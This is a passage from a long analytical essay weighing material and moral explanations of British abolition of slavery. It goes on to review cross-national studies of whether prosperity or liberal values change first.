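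David Brion Davis, another historian of slavery, proposed that antislavery suited the employers of wage labour. Condemning slavery made factory work look free by comparison, and employers could believe this sincerely without calculating the benefit. His theory would explain why compassion was so selective. In The New York Review of Books, Davis asks how politicians who were unmoved by the starving Irish, or by children working in mines, could have acted on benevolence alone. Figueroa and Fouka found some support for the idea that antislavery distracted from grievances at home, since MPs' votes against slavery responded to labour unrest. But the votes of MPs who were manufacturers responded no more than those of other MPs, although manufacturers had the most to gain on Davis's theory.

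### What abolition cost

Later research largely refuted Williams's claim about declining profits. Seymour Drescher argued in *Econocide* (1977) that abolishing the trade was like economic suicide for an important part of the British economy. The figures in Kaufmann and Pape's *Explaining Costly International Moral Action* (1999) show why. British ships carried 52% of all slaves taken across the Atlantic between 1791 and 1805, British colonies grew 55% of the world's sugar in 1805–06, and both shares were rising. After 1807, competitors who could still import slaves expanded quickly, and by 1850 Britain's share of world sugar production had fallen to 15%.

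Kaufmann and Pape estimate that the whole effort against the slave trade cost Britain about 1.8% of its national income a year from 1808 to 1867 and led to some 5,000 British deaths, mostly from disease. (The cost items they list add up to slightly more, 1.95%.) Naval patrols, diplomacy and compensation to slave owners account for only 0.14 percentage points. Most of the rest is income Britain would have earned from the slave trade and from business with the West Indies, so the estimate may be too high if merchants found other profitable uses for their ships and capital.

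Abolitionists did not knowingly agree to pay this much. They expected other countries to follow Britain's lead soon, and according to Animal Charity Evaluators, they did not think abolition would seriously damage the economy. Better evidence of what people were willing to sacrifice comes from later decades, when some of the costs had become obvious. Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025) reports on research by the economic historians Yi Jie Gwee and Hui Ren Tan into the naval patrols off West Africa. At their peak around 1850, the patrols occupied over 14% of the Royal Navy's fleet. Some MPs repeatedly tried to end them. Gwee and Tan found that principled opposition to the slave trade explained the votes to keep the patrols better than economic interest did.

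The compensation is harder to interpret. Marginal Revolution treats it as a sign of how much taxpayers would pay to end a wrong, but Brown sees it as a concession to property owners, many of whom feared that Parliament might confiscate other kinds of property next. Both views are reasonable, since the public did pay, but the money went to people who had profited from slavery and none went to those they had enslaved.

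The sacrifice may not have come from concern for Africans. Kaufmann and Pape think the core supporters, mostly middle-class Protestants outside the Church of England, wanted above all to root out corruption in their own society, and saw the slave trade as part of it. That motive was still moral, and plainly not financial.

These findings rule out the simple claim that Britain abandoned slavery because the country as a whole had stopped profiting from it. Other economic explanations remain possible, since a country can give up something profitable when the people who profit from it lose influence. In *Antislavery in What We Owe the Future* (2023), Wyman-McCarthy observes that Williams's claim about the rise of free-market ideology has lasted better than his claim about profits. As industry grew, a smaller share of the country's wealth depended on sugar, even while the sugar trade prospered.

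### Petitions from industrial parishes

Figueroa and Fouka tested whether industry and antislavery grew in the same places. They traced 12,124 petitions against the slave trade or slavery to some 9,100 parishes in England and Wales, over fourteen years of campaigning between 1788 and 1833. No one recorded how industrial each parish was from year to year, so they used two substitutes. One was the share of a parish that lay over coal, multiplied by the country's total coal consumption that year. The other was the number of water mills in the parish in the fifteenth century, multiplied by an index of national industrial output. Early mills are a useful guide because they indicate both water power and a tradition of mechanical skill.

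The equation they estimated is, in words,

log(1 + petitions) = β × (local suitability for industry × national growth of industry) + parish effect + year effect + error.

The parish effect accounts for anything about a parish that did not change, such as a long tradition of dissent, and the year effect accounts for anything that affected all parishes at once, such as a national campaign. A positive β means that petitioning grew faster in parishes suited to industry as the country industrialised.

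Antislavery petitioning grew more in industrialising parishes. Over the whole period, petitions rose about 19% more in the parishes with the most coal than in those with none, and about 21% more in parishes with ten early mills than in those without any. These percentages are rough, because most parishes sent no petition in most years. The effects became smaller but remained clear after Figueroa and Fouka allowed for terrain, distance from London and other features, and adding the number of Quaker meeting houses hardly changed them. Industrialising parishes also petitioned more for parliamentary reform and Catholic rights, but not in defence of slavery, so they were not simply petitioning more about everything.

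Medieval mills might have stood in places that were already unusual, so Figueroa and Fouka also used the slope of the land and the flow of water to predict where mills were. This made the estimated effect about twenty times as large. They suggest several reasons, including errors in the medieval records, but such a large increase is a reason to doubt the estimate. Hilly parishes with fast streams may have differed in other ways, such as how much control landlords and the established church had over them.

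Evidence about individuals depends less on such assumptions. An 1806 antislavery petition from Manchester survives with 2,348 signatures, and local historians used trade directories to identify the occupations of 281 signatories. Manufacturers were the largest group among those identified, and they tended to sign earlier than others. But directories probably listed factory owners more often than weavers, so the number of workers who signed may have been much larger than it looks.

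In 1833 MPs voted on the terms of the Abolition Act. Figueroa and Fouka counted an MP as antislavery if he voted at least once for low compensation and a short apprenticeship. The table compares groups of MPs after adjusting for slave ownership, party, religion, education and constituency.

| MPs | Linked to slave ownership | Difference in chance of an antislavery vote |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers | one member | +27 percentage points |
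| Merchants | 30% | −2 (not distinguishable from zero) |
| Gentry | 15% | −1 (not distinguishable from zero) |
| Titled nobility | 7% | −10 (not distinguishable from zero) |

Slave owners were 21 percentage points less likely to vote against slavery than otherwise similar MPs, so material interest clearly mattered. Few nobles owned slaves, yet nobles were not keen on abolition, which Figueroa and Fouka take as a sign that values mattered too. The difference for nobles is too uncertain to be strong evidence by itself, but speeches provide better evidence. Manufacturers talked more about harm and fairness, and less about loyalty and authority, than other MPs did, even when the debate was not about slavery. Their views on free trade did not explain their votes, which counts against Williams's argument. A wish to save taxpayers' money might explain their support for low compensation, but not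 for a shorter apprenticeship.

Figueroa and Fouka conclude that industry gave money and influence to people who had little to lose from abolition and already disapproved of slavery. Once these people joined the campaign, others found it easier and more worthwhile to join. This helps the materialist explain the timing of abolition, because without industry the same people would have had less power. But it does not show that industry gave them their values, and Figueroa and Fouka list the origin of those values as an open question.

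The Quakers show that values can also determine economic interests. Among prominent men, Quakers were the group most likely to join the society of 1787. Few of them had income from slavery by then, partly because the Quakers had expelled members who traded in slaves.

Petitioning grew enormously across the whole country, but the study's year effects remove everything that raised it in all parishes at once. The estimates therefore show why Lancashire petitioned more than Dorset, but they don't measure how much less Britain as a whole would have petitioned without industry.

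### Why old arguments began to work

Some of the arguments against slavery were centuries old when the campaign began. Roman lawyers described slavery as contrary to nature, and European thinkers had discussed natural rights for centuries without concluding that Africans in the Americas should be free. Brown, in *Making Sense of Moral Change*, argues that people usually find ways to live with practices they know to be wrong. He eats meat himself, though he says he can see that the ethical case against it is sound. He thinks historians need to explain why some people in the 1780s acted on a disapproval that many others shared.

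Brown's answer begins with the American Revolution. British critics called the colonists hypocrites for claiming a natural right to liberty while owning slaves. The colonists replied that British ships had brought the slaves. Neither side meant to free anybody, but each had treated slavery as something to be ashamed of, so opposing it became a way to show one's virtue. After losing the war, some Britons also wanted to prove that their empire deserved to exist. Quakers, evangelicals and ambitious young men such as Clarkson all found that antislavery served purposes they already had, though Brown does not think this made them insincere.

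Opposing slavery also required little sacrifice from most supporters. A canvasser in Nottingham was asking people to condemn a practice that hardly any of them took part in. Manchester's cotton manufacturers could demand freedom for slaves in Jamaica and go on buying slave-grown cotton from American planters, whom the Act did not affect.

In Pennsylvania, where slaves were a small part of the population and did much the same work as poor whites, Quaker reformers persuaded their fellow believers to give up slaveholding. In Barbados, where the sugar economy depended on slaves, a few Quakers raised the same objections to slavery and others quickly silenced them. The two communities shared a faith and could hear the same arguments, but in Barbados accepting them would have overturned the whole society. Brown's comparison is informal, and the communities no doubt differed in other ways, but it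 is some of the best evidence in this history that material conditions affect which arguments people will accept.

In *The Honor Code* (2010), the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah gives honour the central role. He compares abolition with the end of duelling in Britain and of footbinding in China. In each case, he says, people had long known the moral arguments, and the practice collapsed only when it became dishonourable. In one rural area south of Beijing, 99% of the population had bound feet in 1889 and none in 1919. Appiah argues that honour contributed to British abolition in three ways. Britons wanted their nation to be worthy of its reputation for liberty, industrial towns competed to send the earliest or largest petitions, and workers felt that slavery degraded all manual labour, including their own. A poem in the *Derby Mercury* in 1823 made the patriotic appeal openly, warning "a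 nation of freemen" that the blood of slaves would stain its honour.

Davis objects that Appiah underrates the arguments against slavery, many of which were new to the people hearing them. Aristotle, Aquinas and even John Locke had accepted or defended slavery, and large numbers of Britons heard the case against it only in the late eighteenth century, even if philosophers already knew it. Brown has also come to give such arguments more weight since writing *Moral Capital*, his 2006 book on the origins of the movement. He points to eighteenth-century attacks on a traditional legal defence of slavery, which held that slaves were captives spared from death in a just war. Davis thinks honour was important but that no single cause explains abolition. His point that the arguments were new to many people fits the model of Strimling and colleagues, in which opinions can change simply because people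 hear an argument more often.

Appeals to national honour fit that model less well, because they rely partly on loyalty and not only on harm, fairness and liberty. *The Moral Geography of British Anti-Slavery Responsibilities* (2012) also emphasises guilt as another side of loyalty, and treats Britons' sense of sharing in their nation's guilt as crucial in getting them to petition and to boycott slave-grown produce. Abolitionists seem to have combined appeals to loyalty with arguments about harm, fairness and liberty, and it is hard to say how many people either would have persuaded alone.

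The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson thinks better arguments are not enough, because power distorts the judgement of those who hold it. One of her examples is the French philosopher Condorcet. He accepted that slavery violated universal rights, but thought emancipation should be gradual because he imagined that freed slaves would form mobs and take revenge. Yet he trusted their former masters, whom he knew to be violent, to teach them how to use freedom. Anderson's remedy is contention, meaning protest, resistance and argument by the oppressed themselves. Contention forces powerful people to listen, and shows them that the oppressed have abilities they had denied.

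In *Why Moral Reasoning is Insufficient for Moral Progress*, Tam replies that the British movement did not work this way. Most of its leaders, petitioners and boycotters were white Britons, and slaves in the colonies had no equal or direct part in it. Tam also thinks many Britons already knew that slavery was wrong but went along with it because their shared idea of British honour included commerce and prosperity. On this account, the abolitionists succeeded by changing that idea.

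Tam is right about the meetings and petitions, but her objection understates what enslaved people did. Olaudah Equiano, who had bought his own freedom, published a widely read account of his life in 1789, and a large rebellion broke out in Jamaica at the end of 1831, less than two years before the Act. Rebellion could change minds by showing that slaves were not content, but it also applied material pressure by making slavery more dangerous and expensive to maintain. The record of 1833 does not show which effect mattered more to Parliament. Anderson's claim about bias has firmer support, since MPs who owned slaves were much less likely than their colleagues to vote against slavery.

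Another philosopher, Nigel Pleasants, thinks the main obstacle was practical. People put up with slavery, he argues, because they could not see how to do without it, and moral argument could not succeed until they believed in a workable alternative, which free wage labour provided. This would explain why industry and antislavery went together even though slavery was still profitable. Research on Brazil cited by Figueroa and Fouka fits this idea, since voters' support for emancipation there depended on how much their district relied on slaves rather than immigrant workers.

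But the alternative to slavery did not have to work as well as people hoped. By the 1820s many Britons believed that free workers would be at least as productive as slaves, a belief that proved largely mistaken on the sugar islands. Abolitionists had to persuade the public that free labour would succeed, so even Pleasants's practical condition depended partly on argument.

### Whether abolition could have failed to happen

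William MacAskill, a philosopher and a founder of the effective altruism movement, uses this history in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) to argue that moral progress is not guaranteed. He thinks abolition was contingent, meaning that it could easily not have happened under the conditions of the time. Much of his case comes from Brown, but Wyman-McCarthy points out that Brown emphasises the unusual circumstances after the American war, while MacAskill emphasises the choices of activists.

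Part of the case for contingency is that a successful mass movement against slavery seems to have arisen only once, whereas farming began independently in several places. If industry or prosperity had made abolition as likely as farming, one might expect several countries to have produced such movements on their own. According to Brown, no country abolished slavery without Britain's example or pressure.

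This inference cannot be tested, because after 1815 Britain used treaties, bribes and its navy against the slave trade of other nations. Without this pressure, France, Brazil or the Netherlands might have developed a strong abolition movement by 1900, or might never have done so, and the historical record would look the same either way. "Only once" is also not quite accurate. Slaves in Saint-Domingue, now Haiti, rose in 1791 and destroyed slavery there without British help, and Pennsylvania passed a law for gradual emancipation in 1780, before the London society existed. The Pennsylvania law came from the same Atlantic network of Quakers as the British campaign, but the Haitian revolution did not.

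Luck alone is also a poor explanation. Suppose that a movement like the British one had the same small chance of starting in every decade, whatever the conditions. If that chance were above about 0.35%, such a movement would probably have started at some point in the previous two thousand years. At 0.35%, the chance of one starting in the forty years after 1750 is only about 1 in 70. So something probably made a movement much more likely in the late eighteenth century. It could have been industry, the American Revolution, wider reading or some combination, and the calculation doesn't show which. This result fits Brown's theory, which holds that the circumstances were special, but not a theory that relies only on a few remarkable people.

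Brown himself thinks the movement was unlikely to start, but that its success became far more likely once it existed. The two Acts depended on political changes that had little to do with slavery. A new ministry took office in 1806 after the prime minister, William Pitt, died, and it lasted about a year. The Reform Act of 1832 brought in a Parliament less friendly to planters. But abolitionists had been lobbying almost continuously since 1787, so they were ready whenever an opportunity came. Brown also says that, after the American Revolution, people could not have gone back to treating slavery as nobody's responsibility, and that Britain might still have had an antislavery movement if Clarkson had died as a child. These concessions fit his own view better than they fit MacAskill's emphasis on individual choices.

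In the 80,000 Hours interview, Rob Wiblin put to Brown the argument that abolition was inevitable because slavery would have become useless in a modern economy. Brown answered that slaves had worked as clerks, soldiers and household servants, and that owners had also exploited them sexually, so machines would not have removed the demand. He knew of no slaveholders in the Americas who had given up slavery because it no longer paid. In *Slave Trade on Trial*, Martinez likewise rejects the idea that the slave trade ended on its own under industrial capitalism.

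Another argument was that people become more humane as they grow richer and better educated. Brown rejected this outright, pointing out that imperial Rome and the slave-trading nations of eighteenth-century Europe were wealthy. His examples show that wealth alone does not make people humane, but they are weaker evidence about the effects of mass education and industrial life, which Rome did not have.

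The difference between a later abolition and none at all also matters. Brown believes slavery could have lasted well into the twentieth century, which would have been a catastrophe for millions of people. But a delay of a hundred years is compatible with a material trend that would have ended slavery eventually. To show that slavery might have lasted indefinitely, MacAskill would need evidence about how it would have fared in rich, literate and democratic societies, and Britain's abolition in 1833 provides very little.

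### What one case can settle

Britain abolished slavery although it was profitable, which disproves the claim that societies keep whatever practices are profitable for them. The case also disproves the claim that a sound moral argument will win wherever people hear it, since the Quakers of Barbados heard one and kept their slaves.

The case also shows that a group can turn against slavery without industrialising first. Quakers in Pennsylvania gave up slaveholding in the 1760s and 1770s, when most people around them still farmed or traded. Such a group may have needed industry to win over a powerful state, but this is less certain, because no comparable state without industry had a movement as large as Britain's. Historians also cannot estimate how much of the change came from industry and how much from moral argument. Industry spread the wealth and influence that campaigners used, and the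 campaigners' arguments gave industrial towns a cause to petition for. If neither would have been effective without the other, their contributions cannot be measured separately.

Whether British values changed depends partly on what counts as a value. If Brown and Tam are right, many Britons in 1750 would have said that slavery was wrong, much as their grandchildren did in 1833. The grandchildren differed mainly in what they were prepared to enforce. Values include what people enforce, so British values did change, but persuasion and incentives may have played different parts in the change. Arguments probably had much of their effect on private opinion before 1787. Turning that opinion into law took people with influence and little to lose, a belief that free labour would work, and a public that felt disgraced by slavery.

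## Whether prosperity or values changed first

If prosperity makes people more tolerant, wealth should rise before tolerance does. The history of one country seldom shows the order clearly, because both tend to change over the same decades, as they did in Britain during abolition. Researchers have therefore compared surveys of values with records of income, schooling, life expectancy and democracy across dozens of countries, but they have reached conflicting conclusions.

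### How a time-lagged test works

People in rich countries hold more liberal values on average than people in poor ones, but this would be true whichever came first. In a time-lagged test, a researcher asks whether a country's earlier wealth helps to predict its later values, after allowing for the values it already had. The researcher then swaps wealth and values and asks the question again. In the simplest version, each country has a score for wealth, W, and a score for values, V, at two dates, and the researcher estimates two equations:

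V₂ = a + bV₁ + cW₁ + error

W₂ = d + eW₁ + fV₁ + error

b and e measure how strongly a country's earlier score predicts its later score on the same measure. Among countries that started with the same values, c is how much later values differ for each extra point of earlier wealth. Among countries that started equally rich, f is how much later wealth differs for each extra point of earlier values. If c is clearly above zero and f is not, wealth seems to change first. If both are above zero, each seems to influence the other.

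The four countries in this table are invented, with scores from 0 to 100.

| Country | Wealth at first | Values at first | Wealth later | Values later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 20 | 30 | 26 |
| B | 60 | 20 | 70 | 34 |
| C | 20 | 60 | 30 | 62 |
| D | 60 | 60 | 70 | 70 |

A and B start with the same values, but B is 40 points richer and ends with values 8 points higher. The same is true of C and D, so c is 8/40, or 0.2. A and C start equally poor and both end with wealth of 30, even though C starts with more liberal values. So f is zero, and in this invented world wealth affects values but not the reverse.

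Nobody could have worked this out from A and D alone, because D is both richer and more liberal at each date. Most real countries resemble A or D, so the results depend heavily on exceptions, such as rich oil states with restrictive norms, and on how accurately researchers have measured them. Poor measurement can also exaggerate the effect of wealth. Rich countries were often fairly liberal to begin with, so if a survey records their earlier values inaccurately, some of the liberalism they already had will appear in the equation as an effect of wealth.

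Ruck, Bentley and Lawson (2020), in *Cultural prerequisites of socioeconomic development*, point out that time order cannot prove a cause but can rule one out. If changes in wealth consistently come after changes in values, wealth did not cause them. But when one change consistently comes first, a third factor may have caused both. Suppose new schools raise incomes after ten years and tolerance after twenty. Incomes will then predict tolerance ten years ahead, even if money has no effect on it. Ruling out a cause also requires correct dates, and dating a change in values is difficult when there were no surveys at the time.

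### Evidence that development came first

In *The Dynamics of Democracy, Development and Cultural Values*, Spaiser, Ranganathan and colleagues (2014) studied 65 countries from 1981 to 2006. They measured development with the Human Development Index, which combines income per person, schooling and life expectancy. Their measure of democracy gave weight to civil liberties and human rights, and they used Welzel's survey measure of emancipative values. They compared thousands of possible equations for how each measure changed from one year to the next, without starting from a theory of what causes what, and preferred equations that fitted well with few terms.

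In the best equation, emancipative values rose at a rate proportional to development multiplied by democracy, so neither had much effect without the other. A country with the same development as its neighbour but a quarter of the democracy score would see its values rise a quarter as fast. Values helped only marginally to predict democracy and did not help to predict development. This contradicts Inglehart and Welzel's theory that prosperity changes values, which then bring democracy.

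Emancipative values appeared to have no effect on development because two effects cancelled each other. When Spaiser and colleagues separated the parts of the index, they found that life expectancy rose faster in countries with strong emancipative values, while income grew more slowly. Girls' schooling also rose faster in these countries. So values did seem to matter for development, though they did not make countries richer. Income did not directly predict a rise in emancipative values, and the best predictors were life expectancy and human rights.

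These results come from an unusual quarter-century. Chile, South Africa and Albania all became democratic quickly in the late 1980s or early 1990s, partly because of outside events such as the end of the Cold War. In a period like that, a country could easily become democratic before public opinion changed. The World Values Survey also covers each country only about every five years, so most of the yearly figures for values must be estimates for the years between surveys.

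Spaiser and colleagues also seem to disagree with Alexander and colleagues, who found that extending rights did not increase sexual tolerance. But both findings could be correct, because Alexander and colleagues looked at changes in rights, whereas Spaiser and colleagues looked at their level. Sweden, for example, had extensive rights throughout the period, and its score for emancipative values rose from 0.41 in the early 1980s to 0.75 by 2005–07, according to Welzel's appendix to *Freedom Rising*. A country like this supports the idea that established rights encourage liberal values, but it has no new rights that could explain the rise.

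### Evidence that values came first

Ruck and colleagues studied data on 109 nations across the twentieth century and reached the opposite conclusion. Their surveys, with 476,583 participants, began only in 1990, so they used people's decade of birth as a stand-in for historical time. Like Inglehart, they assume people largely keep the values they form when young, so the answers of people born in the 1920s should roughly reflect values at the time that generation came of age.

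Ruck and colleagues derived two scores from 64 survey questions. People score high on "secular-rationality" if religion matters little to them, they take part in politics and they respect individual rights. People score high on "cosmopolitanism" if they would accept foreigners, homosexuals or people of another race as neighbours. The researchers then tested whether each score predicted income, schooling, democracy and life expectancy ten or twenty years later, and whether those measures predicted later scores. Their equations allowed for persistent differences between nations and between language families, since neighbouring nations with related languages may copy one another.

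Secular-rationality predicted later growth in income and secondary schooling, and cosmopolitanism predicted later democracy. All the reported links exceed 10% on a standardised scale, with a 95% probability range that excludes zero. Neither income nor democracy predicted any other measure, including values. Life expectancy was another starting point, because it predicted later schooling and democracy, and no other measure predicted it.

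Tolerance of outsiders, or cosmopolitanism, is closer than secularism to the moral changes that reformers argued for, but its result is less striking. Cosmopolitanism came before democracy, but neither cosmopolitanism nor growth came before the other. When Ruck and colleagues replaced the cosmopolitanism score with its separate components, such as trust in people from other groups, the components predicted income. The result for growth therefore depends on how researchers combine the survey questions.

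Using birth decades raises a more serious problem. A Swede born in 1925 might have become more tolerant in her fifties because her country had become rich and safe. If she answered a survey in 1999, her tolerance would count as evidence about values in her youth, before most of the wealth arrived. The surveys of sexual norms showed that people do change in this way.

Ruck and colleagues have a partial answer. The gaps between generations stay fairly stable over time, and in simulations their method still worked when whole populations slowly changed their views. Their equations also give each nation its own baseline, which can absorb a shift that affects all its generations equally, but this removes the shift from the test. If prosperity makes everyone in a country more tolerant at once, data on birth decades cannot show when that happened. The study is therefore better evidence about the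 values people acquire while growing up than about how adults' values change.

### Evidence of influence in both directions

Welzel and Inglehart (2013), in *Evolution, Empowerment and Emancipation*, also reconstructed the past from differences between generations. They used the difference in scores between a country's youngest people and those born ten years earlier to estimate how much the country's values had changed in a decade. This gave them estimates for 96 societies back to the 1940s, which they compared with records of economic resources and democracy for each decade. They argue that values change before legal rights do, and the Centre for Independent Studies (2015), in a review of Welzel's book, reports the same order. Spaiser and colleagues, however, found that democracy came first.

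Welzel also tested whether wealth and emancipative values predicted each other in 49 nations. *Cultures and Persons* (Smith and Bond, 2019) reports that higher levels of each predicted a later rise in the other. Smith and Bond also cite the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, who found that wealth and values of personal autonomy influenced each other over ten-year intervals, and a study of 68 nations that found the same mutual influence between wealth and individualism, trust and the importance of enjoying life.

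Many of the 49 nations had missed the early surveys, so Welzel filled the gaps by extending their later trends backwards. For a country that scored 0.40 in 1995 and 0.50 in 2005, the extended trend gives 0.30 in 1985. If the country's values had stayed at 0.40 until an economic boom in the late 1990s, the estimate would show them rising well before the boom. The method could also hide a change that did come early. The filled-in figures therefore provide no separate evidence about whether prosperity or values changed first.

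It is also uncertain how strongly prosperity and values influence each other. In the appendix to *Freedom Rising*, Welzel compares 162,029 people in 83 societies. An index of technological advancement, which largely reflects income, schooling and internet access, has a coefficient of 0.21 for emancipative values, compared with 0.09 for an index of democratic tradition. This suggests that material resources matter more than political history. But the comparison uses one survey from each society, so it cannot show whether the resources or the values came first.

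### Why the studies disagree

| | Nations | Period | Source of the earlier values | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spaiser and colleagues | 65 | 1981–2006 | Surveys from the period | Development and democracy precede emancipative values |
| Ruck and colleagues | 109 | 1900–2000 | Birth decades of people surveyed since 1990 | Secular values precede growth and schooling, and cosmopolitan values precede democracy |
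| Welzel, as reported by Smith and Bond | 49 | Since the first surveys in 1981 | Surveys, with trends extended backwards | Wealth and emancipative values each precede the other |

The studies' results differ partly because they cover different periods. Most of the countries that industrialised early were already rich in 1981, so Spaiser and colleagues could not observe how they became rich. Timing may also partly explain their finding that emancipative values slow income growth. These values are strongest in rich countries, and poor countries can grow faster for a while by adopting technology that rich ones already have. Ruck and colleagues cover the whole twentieth century but have no surveys from its first ninety years.

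The studies also measure different things as "values". Someone can be secular without being tolerant, as the surveys of sexual norms in China showed. A finding that countries with more secular people later grew faster may reflect those people's attitude to science or religious authority, and it is weak evidence on whether tolerance makes a country rich. "Prosperity" is also a broad term. Spaiser and Ruck agree more about income than their conclusions suggest, because neither found that higher income directly raises the values they measured. Both found that life expectancy mattered, although in Ruck's results it preceded schooling and democracy rather than values. Any effect of money may depend on whether people use it to live longer and more securely.

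A third factor, such as education, could also drive both wealth and values. Education can raise a person's earnings and expose her to unfamiliar people and arguments. Another candidate is diffusion, the spread of values from one country to others. Alexander and colleagues tested for diffusion in 47 societies, using surveys about 17 years apart on average. The researchers scored every measure from 0 to 1. A one-point rise in a country's life opportunities went with a 0.28-point rise in its acceptance of sexual freedoms. A one-point rise in average acceptance among other countries with a similar culture went with a 0.27-point rise. When the researchers took account of secularism instead of life opportunities, the figure for similar countries fell to 0.18. They measured all the changes over the same years, so the comparison cannot show which came first. Countries with similar cultures may also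 have changed together because the same things happened to all of them.

Ruck and colleagues suspect that secular and cosmopolitan values began in Western Europe and spread most easily to places with related languages and customs. Countries where more people descend from Europeans score higher on these values, and the correlation is strongest for descent from speakers of Germanic languages. But European settlers also took schools, laws and capital with them, so researchers cannot use ancestry to separate the spread of ideas from the spread of everything else. Ruck and colleagues do not know why the values arose in Western Europe and allow that it may have been an accident.

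Even knowing for certain whether prosperity or values changed first would not show whether argument was the proximate cause. Spaiser and colleagues would have liked to follow the same people and their children for 20 or 30 years, recording their incomes, rights and values, but no such data existed. Such a study could show whether a person's values changed after her own circumstances did, and could also record whom she had talked to.

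### Whether countries are growing more alike

Jackson and Medvedev (2024) found in *Worldwide divergence of values* that national values moved further apart between 1981 and 2022. If wealth made people liberal everywhere, poor countries should instead come to resemble rich ones as they catch up. The study used 40 questions asked in every round of the World Values Survey, with answers from 406,185 people in 76 countries. The standard deviation of the national averages, which measures how widely countries are spread, grew for 27 of the 40 questions.

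Differences between countries grew most on questions about personal freedom. The standard deviation rose by 141% for whether homosexuality can be justified, 94% for prostitution, 61% for euthanasia and 42% for whether children should learn obedience. When first surveyed about obedience, 39% of Australians and 32% of Pakistanis thought it important. By the latest surveys, the figure had fallen to 18% in Australia and risen to 49% in Pakistan.

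Hong Kong and Canada make a better test of the effect of wealth, because income per person in both places rose from about $25,000 in 2000 to about $50,000 in 2020. On a scale from 0 to 1, acceptance of homosexuality rose from 0.49 to 0.74 in Canada and from 0.29 to 0.44 in Hong Kong, so the gap between them widened from 0.20 to 0.30 despite similar income growth. But Hong Kong passed from British to Chinese rule in 1997, and Jackson and Medvedev accept that this may have affected its people's values.

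The gap between two countries' values can widen even if both countries end up in the same place. Suppose both go through the same change, which starts slowly, speeds up and then levels off, but one is some decades behind. When 12% of people in the leading country accept the new value, 2% do in the other, a gap of 10 points. The gap grows to 46 points when the leader reaches 73% and the follower 27%, then shrinks back to 10 when they reach 98% and 88%. To someone who saw only the first half of this process, the countries would seem to be diverging permanently.

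Some of the evidence fits this pattern. In Welzel's figures, emancipative values changed by more than 0.05 in 42 countries with at least three rounds of surveys, and they rose in 41 of them. Japan, South Korea and Taiwan moved in the same direction as Sweden, but less far. China was the exception, falling from 0.43 to 0.34. Jackson and Medvedev also found that divergence has slowed. Moral argument theory predicts something similar, and the test in 94 societies gave some support to the idea that liberal societies change faster. But a delay cannot explain why Pakistanis came to value obedience more. It also fits poorly with the African and Asian averages on the seven most divergent questions, which have stayed roughly level.

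Wealth was still the strongest predictor of which countries had similar values in the latest round of surveys, with a standardised coefficient of 0.59. The coefficient for geographical closeness rose from 0.16 in the first round to 0.35, so neighbouring countries have become more alike while the world as a whole has become less alike. Jackson and Medvedev found that richer countries had more distinctive values within Europe, but they found no clear relation in Asia or Africa. This counts against the view that a given level of wealth produces much the same values everywhere. Wealth could still have an effect, but its size, and perhaps its direction, would depend on a region's religion and history.

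Norms about everyday conduct have changed more uniformly. *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* (Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 25,422 people in 90 societies. Respondents judged how appropriate various behaviours would be in different situations, such as laughing aloud in a library or kissing in a job interview. For twelve kinds of behaviour, the researchers could compare the answers from 22 societies with those from a survey conducted in 2000–2003.

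On a six-point scale, crying became more acceptable in all 22 societies, by 0.56 points on average. Listening to music on headphones also became more acceptable, by 0.48 points, while flirting and arguing became less acceptable, by 0.34 and 0.31. The overall shift towards permissiveness was only 0.03 points, but the pattern of increases and decreases was very similar across societies. This weakens the idea that moral values are changing in a different direction in each region, at least in small matters. It does not show that countries became more alike, because a change they all share leaves the differences between them the same.

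Eriksson and colleagues drew three predictions from the theory that economic development makes people care more about liberty and harm and less about purity. People should have become more permissive in general, stricter about inconsiderate behaviour and more relaxed about vulgar behaviour. The first prediction was barely right and the second was clearly right, but the third was wrong, because people had become stricter about vulgarity too. They suggest that people may now object to vulgarity because it offends others, which would make it a kind of harm. That is possible, but they proposed it after seeing the result, and a theory becomes hard to refute if the same rule can be about either purity or harm.

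Income also does not explain the differences between societies in this survey. Those that put harm, fairness and liberty above loyalty, authority and purity had more permissive norms, even after Eriksson and colleagues controlled for income per person. The samples were not random, and more than half of the participants were students, although the participants' values matched those in representative surveys fairly well. The analysis of change over time did not include economic growth, so it cannot show that prosperity caused the changes. Some of them may have had more specific causes. For example, far more people now carry a phone that plays music, and people tend to approve of behaviour they often see.

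## What each account predicts if conditions stop changing

The surveys are consistent with prosperity and argument having worked together. The two could have combined in several ways, and each implies a different forecast for a society whose material conditions no longer change.

### Accounts that combine the causes

One combination is Robert Wiblin's theory that fossil fuels gave people the leisure to reflect and the means to act on their conclusions. Ian Morris accepted this as a version of his own theory. A landowner who decides that forced labour is wrong can give it up more easily if he can afford wages or a tractor. In the interview by Wiblin and Harris, Wiblin left open whether reflection leads people to the moral truth or only to the values humans tend to settle on when they reflect a lot. Morris thought the theory had a very good chance of being right, but said one could find a million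 pieces of evidence for it and a million against.

Wiblin suggested that someone who wants people to have better values in 2100 might do more good by working on solar panels than by writing moral philosophy. He thought countries that no longer needed oil from dictators might suddenly realise that dealing with them was wrong. Morris replied that nobody knows whether solar panels would make the world more egalitarian. If Wiblin is right about oil, material conditions and moral argument would both contribute to the change. The argument against dealing with dictators is already familiar, and cheap solar power would remove a reason for ignoring it.

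The philosophers Buchanan and Powell, in *The Evolution of Moral Progress*, put more weight on safety than on leisure. They compare people to a kind of water flea that grows spines and a helmet only if it detects chemical traces of predators while developing. The armour slows the flea down and takes energy to grow, so a flea in safe water is better off without it. Hostility to outsiders can also protect a group, but the group loses trade, marriages and alliances. Buchanan and Powell think humans therefore evolved to become hostile mainly when they grow up with signs of danger from other groups, such as violence, infectious disease or competition for scarce food. Where these signs are rare, people can come to recognise moral duties to outsiders. They call this inclusive morality a "luxury good", because it is likely to be widespread and stable only in very favourable conditions.

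Some of their evidence comes from the ultimatum game, in which one player decides how to split a sum with a stranger. The stranger says beforehand which offers they will accept, and if the offer is too low, neither player gets anything. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich and others found that people from societies with developed markets were much more likely to treat strangers fairly. This supports the claim that people's treatment of outsiders depends on their surroundings. It is weaker evidence about safety in particular, because markets also reward people who deal fairly with strangers.

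Buchanan and Powell think safety gives people an opportunity to become inclusive, but whether they take it depends on markets, contact between groups, better moral concepts and better reasoning. They also think people respond to the dangers they believe in, whether or not these are real. A politician who convinces voters that foreigners threaten them could therefore undo moral gains even if the country is as safe as ever.

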